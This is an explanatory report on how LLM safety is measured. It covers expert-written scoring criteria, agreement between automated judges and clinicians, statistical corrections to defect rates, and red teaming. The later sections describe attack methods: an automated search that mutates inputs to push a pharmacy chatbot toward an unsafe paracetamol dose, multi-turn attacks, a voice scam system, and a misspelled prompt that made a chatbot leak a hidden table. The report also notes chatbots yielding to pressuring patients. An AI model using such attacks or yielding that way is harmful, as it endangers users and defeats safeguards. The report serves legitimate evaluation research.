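The models' criteria tended to restate the question. For the weight-loss question, one model wrote: "The response advises against any potentially harmful or unsustainable diet plans." This criterion should have specified which diets are harmful, because without that a judge must work it out for itself. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each that called for follow-up questions to the user, while the models wrote none.

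The gap on safety widened once the dietitians and models had answers to read. Dietitians then added or revised an average of two criteria each on diet safety, compared with 0.2 for the models. One dietitian, for example, ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. Szymanski and colleagues found that people often wrote new criteria in response to something wrong or missing, while the models mostly described what was already there. With groups of only five, the exact averages mean little, but the contrast fits the experts' job of noticing what a plausible answer lacks.

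Expert criteria need checking too, because a rule that suits one question can do harm in a general guideline, and a judge would still apply it. For a question about a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease, a dietitian set the daily fluid goal at half an ounce per pound of body weight. That comes to about two litres for a 140-pound woman, but about 4.4 litres for a 300-pound man, which is well above usual advice.

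### Twelve weeks with a development team

Companies also have to fit experts into a development schedule. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on a university team building InstructAI, a chatbot that advises university instructors on their teaching. One researcher joined the team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, observed 70.8 hours of its work and interviewed the people involved. The team's three developers were not experts in teaching, so they turned to consultants at the university's teaching centre. The study identifies four practices.

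The developers wanted example conversations with experts, to train the chatbot and to compare its answers against. They hoped to record real consultations, but recording might have discouraged instructors from speaking openly. Staged conversations with four participants produced transcripts that took too long to clean up. The developers then built a simulator in which a chatbot played an instructor with a problem and experts typed their advice. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, produced more than 130 dialogues this way.

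Since 130 dialogues were too few for training, the team generated synthetic ones in the same style, bringing the total to 1,000. It had no time to check the synthetic dialogues directly and assessed only the chatbot it trained on them. Most of the training examples therefore imitated experts without any expert having approved them.

The developers drafted criteria from online guides to good practice and found them generic. One developer guessed that these criteria were a six out of ten and that experts could raise them to a nine. The team then held three 90-minute workshops with two experts in each, for a total of nine hours of expert time. The experts revised the draft, compared the judge's ratings with their own and tried out the chatbot. They made the criteria more descriptive and clarified the scales. But they couldn't rerun the judge to see how new wording affected its ratings, so they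 made only small changes.

At first, experts scored the chatbot's conversations. They had to read each one in full, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a reason. This soon proved too tedious, so the developers took over, confident that the workshops had taught them how an expert would score. They also adjusted the automated judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to those of the experts and developers, and used the judge to compare InstructAI with a standard GPT model. The technical lead complained that adding to the prompt could change the judge's scores.

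By then the experts influenced most scores only through the written criteria and the developers' memory of the workshops. The study doesn't test how well the developers stood in for them.

The team also tended to treat a criterion as unimportant if nearly every answer scored perfectly on it. That makes sense for comparing two models, but a safety test needs some criteria that every acceptable version passes. The pharmacy should keep "sends people with chest pain to emergency care" even if the chatbot has never failed it, because the next version might fail.

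One expert could get through only two or three simulated conversations at a time before the problems began to repeat, and suggested speaking instead of typing. Several found the workshops confusing because the judge was evaluating the chatbot while they were evaluating the judge's criteria, and they kept returning to how they wanted the chatbot to behave. Another asked for the criteria beforehand and more time to connect them with real work. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts need some understanding of how such systems work. Without it, they may write poor criteria, or contribute knowledge without understanding what they have agreed to.

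Ownership was a more personal worry. One consultant said they were giving "all my tips and tricks" to a simulator that was trying to take their job. Once the team had turned that advice into synthetic dialogues and trained a model on them, the advice became hard to trace to the person who gave it. The experts accepted this largely because they trusted their own university. They said they would be less comfortable helping a for-profit company, so a pharmacy chain can't count on the same goodwill. Szymanski and colleagues recommend consent forms that spell out each use, licence-style limits on reuse, and credit or shared rights where an expert's work shapes the product.

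The study covered one team at one institution and ended before the chatbot was used long-term. It provides good evidence of how expert involvement decreases under time pressure, but cannot show how much the experts improved the chatbot's advice.

### Who counts as an expert

The consultants qualified through years of practice, but for some harms professional training is not the most relevant knowledge. Wallach and colleagues discuss who should label text that demeans social groups. Sociolinguists can recognise the linguistic patterns, members of the groups know what it is like to be demeaned, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. Wallach and colleagues call the group members "experiential experts" and suggest they might catch text that calls people with disabilities "inspirational". A list of insults would miss this because it sounds like praise.

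Experience also has limits. In the dietitian study, lay users wrote no criteria about whether a diet was safe. They wanted affordable food, plain language and clear lists of ingredients. Those are good criteria, since a safe diet is of little use to a customer who can't understand or afford it, but they don't set a safe limit on the calorie deficit.

*Towards Automated Evaluation of Socio-Technical Harms in LLMs*, presented at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, sets out four categories of harmful behaviour based on moral philosophy and international documents on AI governance. Philosophers, legal scholars and social scientists helped develop the categories. The researchers calibrated them with a survey of 250 lay users, then turned them into scoring criteria. A judge applies these criteria to each turn of a conversation in which another model tries to provoke harm.

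A random survey of 250 people can show whether the public broadly shares the professionals' view of what is harmful, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. But a group that makes up 2% of the population would have about five people in the survey, and their answers would hardly move the average. The survey could easily miss the problem with "inspirational".

The choice of expert depends on what is in dispute. Clinicians should judge whether fasting endangers someone on insulin, because that is a question of fact. Wheelchair users should mostly be the ones to judge whether a phrase demeans them, though they may disagree with one another. A public survey is most justified when a company must decide how much weight to give each harm, but a majority may still undervalue harms that affect only a few people.

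### Letting a model draft the criteria

Criteria written by experts are expensive. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, nearly ten per dialogue. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such scoring schemes, gives cost as the main reason researchers are trying to automate the work.

The dietitian study used models from 2023 and 2024, which are far behind current ones, and gave them only minimal instructions, so its weak results don't settle whether models can write these criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) still found that models write sensible but generic criteria when given no examples. Giving them relevant domain knowledge reduced both missed and invented criteria, though it could also produce more overlapping ones. Criteria that looked more like human-written ones did not necessarily lead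 to better scoring.

The most favourable evidence comes from software that turns recorded medical appointments into notes for the patient's record. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had 20 clinicians write weighted criteria for 823 cases. Each clinician also picked the best and worst of several AI-written notes. The researchers accepted a set of criteria only if an automated judge scored the clinician's best note above the worst in all three runs. Of the 5,797 sets, 3,060 passed. Clinicians who could recognise a good note could not always explain their choice in criteria that the judge could apply.

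OpenAI's o3 model then wrote its own criteria for every case. Each set cost about two cents, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. The researchers ranked ten notes per case by each set of criteria and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For the first four versions of the software, rankings from two clinicians' criteria agreed better with each other (0.47 to 0.57) than with rankings from the model's criteria (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, the model's rankings agreed with a clinician's (0.42 to 0.46) at least as well as two clinicians' rankings agreed with each other (0.38 to 0.43).

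About two thirds of that shift came from a fall in agreement between clinicians. The notes had improved so much that most scored near the top, which left little to rank them by. Shah and colleagues attribute the rest to the model's criteria improving, but o3 wrote only one set per case, so a change in the notes is more likely. The company that makes the software funded the study. The study tested whether notes matched what was said in the appointment, not whether the care was safe. Shah and colleagues still want clinicians to define what is correct, and recommend model-written criteria for broad routine checks alongside a smaller expert-written set.

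In the dietitian study, experts, lay users and models all began to write similar criteria once they had seen the same answers, often about features those answers already had, such as bulleted lists. A model's draft could narrow an expert's attention in the same way, so it seems safer to ask the dietitian to list the dangers before seeing the draft, and then to use the draft to look for any they missed.

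Another option is to have physicians write answers and let a model extract the criteria. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a model breaks a physician's answer into facts and turns each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply identifies norovirus as the likely cause or wrongly suggests antibiotics for a viral infection. Physicians already know how to answer patients, so this spares them the unfamiliar task that confused the teaching consultants. But the criteria may omit anything the physician forgot to mention. *RubricRAG* also points out that physicians' written answers don't always satisfy the criteria that other physicians wrote for HealthBench.

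## How far automated judges agree with people and specialists

A team can check whether an automated judge applies its criteria correctly by having people score the same replies and counting how often the scores match. Published agreement rates are often high. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a GPT-5.4-mini judge gave the same label as trained annotators to 3,685 of 3,864 items, or 95.4%.

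### Agreement by chance

Most replies in a safety test are harmless, which makes high agreement easy to reach. If 2% of outputs are harmful, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 98% of the time and misses every harmful output. An agreement rate of 95.4% is impressive if annotators marked half the items as failures, but if they marked only 5%, a judge that passed everything would do about as well.

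Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that two scorers would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the judge that never flags anything, actual and chance agreement are both 98%, so kappa is 0. The pharmacy's judge flagged 50 of 1,000 conversations and the clinicians flagged 40, with 30 in common, so they agreed on 970. By chance, they would both flag 0.2% of conversations (5% × 4%) and both pass 91.2% (95% × 96%), for a total chance agreement of 91.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.914) ÷ (1 − 0.914), or about 0.65.

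Kappa still combines two kinds of error that matter differently. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. The pharmacy's judge has a sensitivity of 75% (30 of 40) and a specificity of 97.9% (940 of 960). A safety team needs both numbers, because a single agreement figure might not show that a judge misses a quarter of the harmful replies.

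### Tests on harmful content

Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 language models as judges, with five kinds of prompt, in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*. Their 534 items covered eight categories, including illegal activity, malicious code, personal information and brand damage. GPT-4o with a prompt that made it reason step by step did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct.

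A judge with that score could still be wrong about most of what it flags in real use. The researchers balanced their test so that roughly half the items in each category were violations. A judge with 96% sensitivity and 96% specificity would score 0.96 on that test. If 20 of 1,000 replies were harmful, the same judge would flag about 19 of them and 39 of the harmless ones. About two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms, and the measured defect rate would be 5.8% instead of 2%.

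One person labelled all 534 items, so the study cannot show how often a second person would have agreed. In its tests, asking a model to review its own verdict usually made the results slightly worse. Llama 3.3 sometimes refused to judge harmful text, and content filters kept OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini out of the comparison. Models built as safety filters did worse on average than a general model of similar size, largely because they could not adapt to criteria such as brand damage.

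*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. It pairs each harmful request with four harmful answers and eight harmless ones. The harmless answers include refusals and warnings, but also off-topic text, repetitions of the request and promises such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after them. A scoring method earns full marks on a request only if it rates all four harmful answers above all eight harmless ones.

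The best prompted judge, which used GPT-4o, scored 0.750 out of 1, while ROUGE, an older formula that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, scored 0.823. The judges rarely confused refusals with harmful answers, but they mistook empty promises, which offer help without giving any harmful content, for harmful answers. One widely used judge prompt explicitly states that such promises are safe. GPT-4o nevertheless gave them an average of 0.96 on a scale where 1 is harmful. When the request was for help stealing a neighbour's puppy, it rated an empty promise as more harmful than an answer that described how pet thieves work.

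This result shows that stating a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge will follow it. It is not a good reason to go back to counting words, though. ROUGE needs a harmful reference answer for every request, and the test happened to suit it because an empty promise shares few words with a full answer. GPT-4o is also well behind current models. LlamaGuard, a safety filter, erred in the other direction, giving an average of only 0.08 to one set of harmful answers that presented their instructions as examples of what not to do.

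### Comparisons with clinicians

Some automated judges agree closely with specialists on narrow tasks. At the Mayo Clinic, physicians and a judge reviewed 1,285 exchanges in which an assistant answered patients' questions about their surgery. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports a kappa of 0.85 between the judge and the physicians. The judge recognised 94.6% of the correct responses and 90.2% of the incorrect ones, so it missed about one incorrect response in ten.

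*SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether chatbots give in to simulated emergency patients who press them for care. Two physicians and a panel of three judge models, which decided by majority, rated 95 conversations. On whether the chatbot had given in, the physicians' kappa with each other was 0.94, and the panel's kappa with each physician was at least as high. But one physician found that the chatbot had avoided the issue in 5% of conversations and the other in 11%, while the panel never used that label and classed more conversations as appropriate refusals. A company that checked only the kappa for giving in would not know that its judge overlooked evasive answers.

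Agreement between automated judges and specialists often varies widely from one criterion to another. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examined replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa between the judges' majority vote and the clinicians' consensus was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to refer the user to help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished what the user had said. The second criterion takes more interpretation, and embellishing a delusion could do real damage. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from Williams and colleagues, who compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria and found that even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of them. *AI Consilium* recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion, which is sound advice for any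 product whose criteria differ in difficulty.

The least favourable recent result for automated judges concerns overconfidence. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, had four current models answer clinical questions, many with important information missing. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave a firm diagnosis or plan that the information didn't support. Of 120 replies, the judge, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged 44% as unsafe, while 6.7% were flagged by a majority of the clinicians, who did not know which model had written each reply.

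Since 6.7% of 120 is only eight replies, Afrasyab collected another 72 that were more likely to be unsafe. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged all six that most clinicians considered unsafe, but it passed only 55% of the safe ones. With only six unsafe cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 61%. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was far less strict. Across 3,534 replies, the two judges had a kappa of 0.19. In 1,147 of their 1,162 disagreements, only GPT-5.4-nano flagged the reply. Clinicians reviewed a sample of these and agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on all 46 that they could judge.

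### How often specialists disagree

All these comparisons treat the specialists as correct, but specialists also disagree with each other. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in health conversations and tested whether the model's reply showed suitable caution. One independent clinician rated 52% of 50 replies as suitably cautious, and another rated 70% that way. The figures for four judge models ranged from 66% to 84%, so even the strictest judge was more lenient than one clinician, though not the other. Some of the shortened conversations were poor tests, since the author's audit found that 14 of the 33 distinct ones could still be answered. Excluding the unsuitable ones widened the gap between judges and clinicians.

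Errors in the specialists' labels can make a good judge look bad, especially when harm is rare. If 2% of replies are harmful, and a clinician catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones, then in 1,000 replies the clinician flags 16 harmful and about 20 harmless ones. A perfect judge would flag none of those 20, so anyone who treated the clinician's labels as the truth would conclude that the judge had missed more than half of the harmful replies.

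The choice of human reference can affect measured agreement as much as the choice of judge. A review of medical studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), describes one judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. The first standard is very easy to meet, because when experts split on a yes-or-no question, either answer matches at least one of them.

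The fairest test is whether an automated judge agrees with specialists as closely as another specialist does. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a group of judge models matched the original expert panels more closely than a second human panel did. The second panel scored only 30 cases, while the models scored 300, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Microsoft's early comparison, on 266 answers, did not include another specialist as a baseline.

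Human labels also need checking for carelessness. One of Afrasyab's three physicians called 5.8% of replies unsafe in one set and 87.8% in the next, giving almost identical explanations for 79 of 90 items. Afrasyab excluded the second set. In a calibration sample, those ratings would have made the judge's false alarms look like correct detections.

Specialists may agree on a view that others reject. For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) had experts label 4,496 chatbot responses for consistency with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The experts agreed closely (kappa 0.80), and an automated judge reached a weighted F1 of 89.8% against their labels. One question asked whether police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily on the basis of crime statistics. The experts marked three chatbots' "yes" answers as contrary to human rights, reasoning that extra patrols produce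 extra arrests, which then seem to justify the patrols. Many criminologists and residents would dispute that label. A judge's accuracy in reproducing such labels can't establish whether the experts' position is right.

### Juries of several models

Combining several judges into a jury may cancel out individual mistakes, but the jury may do no better than its best member. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found that juries were among the best performers, including a three-model jury that agreed with experts on 90% of items about lung cancer care. In the psychosis study, however, the majority vote of Gemini, Qwen and Kimi had a kappa of 0.74 with the clinicians, while Gemini alone had 0.75. Williams and colleagues also found only limited gains from combining judges.

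This is probably because judge models make similar mistakes. A majority vote can't remove mistakes the models share, just as rerunning a single judge doesn't remove its systematic errors. Voting can also discard a correct verdict that only one model reached.

A company that worries more about missed harm than false alarms can require every model on a jury of automated judges to pass an output. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested this rule on 492 database queries written by language models, whose correctness can be checked by running them. Small unanimous juries of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries and still passed many good ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were on the jury.

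In a safety test, the same rule would miss fewer harmful replies but wrongly flag more harmless ones. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, a jury that must be unanimous to pass a reply misses only 0.8% of the harmful ones but flags 14% of the harmless ones. Both effects are smaller if the judges make the same errors. The rule may still be useful for finding problems, but the jury's raw defect rate would greatly overstate the true rate.

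### Correcting a defect rate

If a team knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the rate. A judge flags some harmful replies correctly and some harmless ones by mistake, so:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

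Solving for the true rate then gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated judges. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, an observed rate of 3% becomes (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3%, which means that more than half of the flags were false alarms.

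Small errors in the specificity greatly change the estimated true rate. The true rate would be 2.5% if the specificity were 99%, and zero if it were 97%. Clinicians who checked 200 harmless replies could measure a specificity of 98% only to within about two percentage points, which isn't precise enough to tell these cases apart.

GPT-5.4-nano's overconfidence scores show the difficulty with real data. An observed rate of 44%, a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.55 give a true rate just below zero, which is impossible. But the study's margin of error allows a specificity of up to 0.67, which would give a true rate of 16%. The clinicians' figure of 6.7% lies between the two. Lee and colleagues provide a formula for the margin of error that includes the uncertainty about the judge. A team that reports a corrected rate should report that margin too.

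### Whether a defect rate is a lower bound

Magooda and colleagues advised treating a measured defect rate as a lower bound on the real one. The correction makes it possible to say when that is true. Missed harms pull the observed rate down, and false alarms push it up. The two cancel when:

true rate = (1 − specificity) ÷ [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the break-even point is 0.02 ÷ 0.22, or about 9%. If more than 9% of replies are harmful, the judge underestimates the harm and the advice is right, but if fewer are, it overestimates the harm. The pharmacy's judge has a break-even point of 7.7%, which is why it reported 5% when the clinicians found 4%.

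The lower-bound claim tends to fail for products in which harm has become rare, which is where companies most want to rely on it. When almost every reply is harmless, false alarms outnumber real failures even if the false-alarm rate is small. At a true rate of 0.1%, the judge with 98% specificity would report about 2.1%, and most further improvements to the product would not show up in that figure.

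The evidence suggests that automated judges can report too many problems or too few. As a judge, GPT-5.4-nano reported far too much overconfidence. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the most common disagreement between clinicians and a GPT-4o judge was over replies that the clinicians rated as best practice and the judge rated as having high potential for harm. The four judges in Afrasyab's second study, however, found less unsafe behaviour than the stricter clinician did.

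*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a more serious undercount, by a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in agents that carry out transactions. For a judge like this, with few false alarms, the observed failure rate is a lower bound, and the true rate could be several times higher. If a judge catches one failure in five, finding none in 1,000 conversations puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.5% rather than 0.3%. If nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity, finding no failures doesn't set an upper limit.

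### Using a small expert sample to correct a large automated one

Any correction for the judge's errors requires human labels, so the team could instead skip the judge, have clinicians label a random sample and report the share they find harmful. Lee and colleagues compared the two options for a fixed number of human labels. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one based on the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. By their formula, if 4% of replies are harmful, the judge's sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 97% before using it improved the estimate.

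Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. The judge scores everything, specialists score a random sample, and the team uses the sample to measure how far off the judge is on average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the basic version for yes-or-no labels:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − specialists' rate on the sample)

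For example, the pharmacy's judge flags 5% of 20,000 conversations. In a random sample of 500 others from the same source, clinicians flag 21 (4.2%) and the judge flags 26 (5.2%). The judge's rate is one percentage point too high on the sample, so the corrected rate is 5% − 1% = 4%. The team doesn't have to estimate sensitivity or specificity. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, this method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

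With the pharmacy's judge, however, the basic method barely improves on using the clinicians alone. Their 500 labels would give a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, and the basic method gives about 1.5. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the specialists' rate and adjusts it by only part of the difference between the judge's two rates, giving more weight to a better judge. Here the best weight is about 0.58, so the estimate is 4.2% + 0.58 × (5% − 5.2%), or about 4.1%, with a margin of about 1.3 points. Clinicians working alone would have to read about 860 conversations to match that. The judge therefore saves them from reading about 360, which is worthwhile, but it does not come close to replacing them.

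The sample that specialists label must be random. Many companies send people the cases that a judge is unsure about. This may be a good use of their time, but those cases are unusually difficult and would misrepresent the judge's average error. Lee and colleagues show that reusing labels from an older test with a different share of harmful replies biases prediction-powered inference, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction still works as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

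### When a judge's errors reverse a comparison

A team choosing between two versions of a chatbot might hope that the judge's errors will cancel out. They do if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions, because then:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

If a judge correctly labels 80% of outputs in one class and 98% in the other, a real gap of one percentage point between two versions shows up as 0.78 points. As long as the judge is better than chance, the gap shrinks but the better version stays ahead.

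In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two equally harmful systems looked different because the judge's error rates differed between them. Such errors can also make the less harmful system look worse. Suppose version A gives harmful replies 4% of the time and version B 3%, and the judge catches 80% of them in both. Version B quotes exact doses, which the judge tends to mistake for dangerous advice, so the judge wrongly flags 3% of B's harmless replies but only 1% of A's. The observed rates are then 4.2% for A and 5.3% for B, and a team that chooses the version with the lower rate releases A, the more harmful one.

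Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two automated judges reversed the ranking of two models on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4, put it about 12 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma 3 had written them.

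Applying one Rogan-Gladen correction to both models made the error worse, putting Gemma 3 between 22 and 33 points behind. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is called Youden's J. When J is small, the division magnifies any mismatch between the models. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model restored the right order but overstated Gemma 3's lead at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a corrected comparison.

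The results of safety and medical tests also depend on which model does the judging. In Afrasyab's first study, the unsafe rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash was 54 points higher when GPT-5.4-nano judged it than when Claude Sonnet 5 did, but the two judges differed by only about 5 points on Grok 4.3. The measured benefit of a safety prompt also fell from 24.7 points to 13.1 when Claude Sonnet 5 did the scoring. In the second study, judges tended to favour models from their own company, and excluding the judge from each model's own company changed which model looked safest.

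Automated judges may also favour machine-written text in general. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* compared replies to patients drafted by clinicians with replies drafted by a GPT-4 tool. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 all rated the tool's drafts higher on completeness, correctness, clarity and empathy. The clinicians who graded the same drafts did not prefer the tool's on all four criteria. A hospital that used only model graders to decide whether the tool should replace clinicians' drafts would have judged the tool too favourably.

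The safest approach is to have specialists label a random sample from each version without knowing which version each conversation came from. That doubles the work and may still not show which version is better when the two are close. If the pharmacy's clinicians labelled 500 conversations per version and the team used PPI++, the margin of error on the difference would be almost two percentage points, too wide to distinguish a 4% rate from a 3% rate. Reducing the margin to one point would take roughly 1,800 labelled conversations per version.

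## Searching for failures with automated tools and human testers

Better labels and larger samples improve estimates only of failures that a team has already defined. Suppose a customer uses her husband's pharmacy account, and the chatbot advises her based on his prescriptions. If nobody thought of shared accounts, no test conversation includes one, and the measured defect rate stays at 4% however many customers this happens to. Someone has to look for such failures, which is the purpose of red teaming.

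A search for failures doesn't need a representative sample, as a measurement does, because one reproducible failure is enough to show that something needs fixing. But a tester who finds six failures in an afternoon has not learned how often customers will encounter them. Finding none doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate either, since nobody knows what share of possible conversations the tester covered.

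*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work of Microsoft's red team, argues that safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure harms people already recognise, so they help little when a model gains a new ability. In one operation, the team explored how a criminal might use a model's persuasiveness. They connected the model to speech software and built a system that could try to scam someone in a spoken conversation. After finding such a harm, a team can define it, write test cases and start measuring it.

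### What an automated search does

An automated search starts with a goal. The tool proposes an input, tries it on the system, scores the reply, changes the input based on the score, and repeats. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, divide changing the input into two jobs: working out why an attempt failed and writing the next one. They found that the search succeeded more often when separate model sessions did these jobs.

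The pharmacy could give such a tool the goal of getting its chatbot to recommend more than the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. The tool might begin by posing as a customer whose headache won't go away. If the chatbot gives the correct limit, the tool changes the customer's age, symptoms or way of writing and tries again, keeping the changes that moved the reply closer to an unsafe dose. Newer tools also plan across several turns. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) explains that a conversation can reach a harmful result even if no single message asks for one.

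A search needs a more accurate judge than a measurement does, because the tool keeps whatever scores well, including replies the judge scored wrongly. Even if the chatbot never recommends an unsafe dose, the tool may build new attempts on the judge's false alarms and collect more of them. A judge that scores empty promises as harmful answers, as several did in Yang and colleagues' test, could steer a whole search towards empty promises. Someone therefore has to read the reported replies and discard the false alarms.

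### Microsoft's experience with more than 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The team usually starts from a possible real-world harm and works backwards to the ways someone might cause it. As the products grew in number and variety, testing everything by hand became impractical, so the team built PyRIT, an open-source tool. It supplies collections of prompts, methods for altering them, automated attack strategies and scorers.

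Bullwinkel and colleagues report that PyRIT helped the team find serious weaknesses faster and cover much more of the possible risks. Repeating an input many times also shows how often it causes a failure. Some work stayed partly manual. To look for gender bias in an image generator, for example, the team sent prompts describing people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" 50 times each, then labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

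The first of the team's three reasons for keeping people involved is subject expertise. Language models could judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, including biological and chemical ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that only experts can evaluate content in these fields accurately. This claim is harder to defend now that a language-model judge at the Mayo Clinic has recognised 90% of incorrect answers about surgery. But physicians had validated that judge on one narrow task, and a tester who finds something unexpected has no validated judge for it.

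Cultural knowledge is the second reason, though Microsoft's evidence on it is mixed. The team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models had received safety training only in English, but their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over to the other languages surprisingly well. All four languages are widely written, however, and the result may not hold for languages with less training text. A test translated from English also keeps the original's idea of what is harmful. A Spanish speaker can judge whether a translated insult is still offensive, but thinking of insults missing from the English test takes someone who knows a particular country, such as Guatemala or Spain.

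The third reason is emotional intelligence, and the team's main example is a chatbot talking to a user in distress. Testers played different people in long conversations, including someone who had lost a loved one, someone seeking mental health advice and someone who intended to harm themselves. The team was also working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests, which would describe each scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and grade the possible harm to the user by severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how the chatbot performed, so the case doesn't show that human testers found anything a tool would have missed.

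The case shows a weakness in searches that assume an attacker. A distressed user isn't trying to get around any rules, and a chatbot could answer a new widow with a brisk list of five tips without breaking any. That reply wouldn't count as a success for a tool designed to elicit forbidden content, but a human tester might notice how cold it felt. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker does, yet they find that most safety research studies attackers.

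Once specialists have written guidelines for such conversations, one model can play the distressed user and another can score the replies. Clinicians would have to check the scoring model on each criterion separately, because the judges in the psychosis study did better on some criteria than on others. Human testing exposes testers to a great deal of disturbing material, so Microsoft's team recommends letting them step away when they need to and supporting their mental health.

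All of this evidence comes from practitioners' experience. Microsoft did not test the same product with and without human testers, and the paper doesn't report how many failures each approach found. The team that wrote it also built PyRIT and does the human testing, so it has reasons to think well of both.

### Scripts against typing

The largest direct comparison of automated and manual attempts comes from Crucible, a public website where people try to make chatbots reveal a secret or break some other rule. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for those who typed every attempt. The success rate was 76.9% with automation alone and 63.1% when users combined it with typing. Automation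 had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges.

Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged 8. One automated session failed 613 times to get a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table, then succeeded on the next try with a slight misspelling. The chatbot's reply began with a refusal but then printed the table's contents, so a judge that looked only for a refusal would have missed the leak. On another challenge, a person got the secret in 12 tries by presenting the request as a riddle.

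Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation does best at systematic exploration and pattern matching, while people sometimes do better on challenges that require creative reasoning. People who succeeded by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automation. The timings for individual types of challenge are too inconsistent to be very useful. On one challenge, manual users were more than six times as fast as automated ones according to the paper's text, but hundreds of times slower according to its table of average times.

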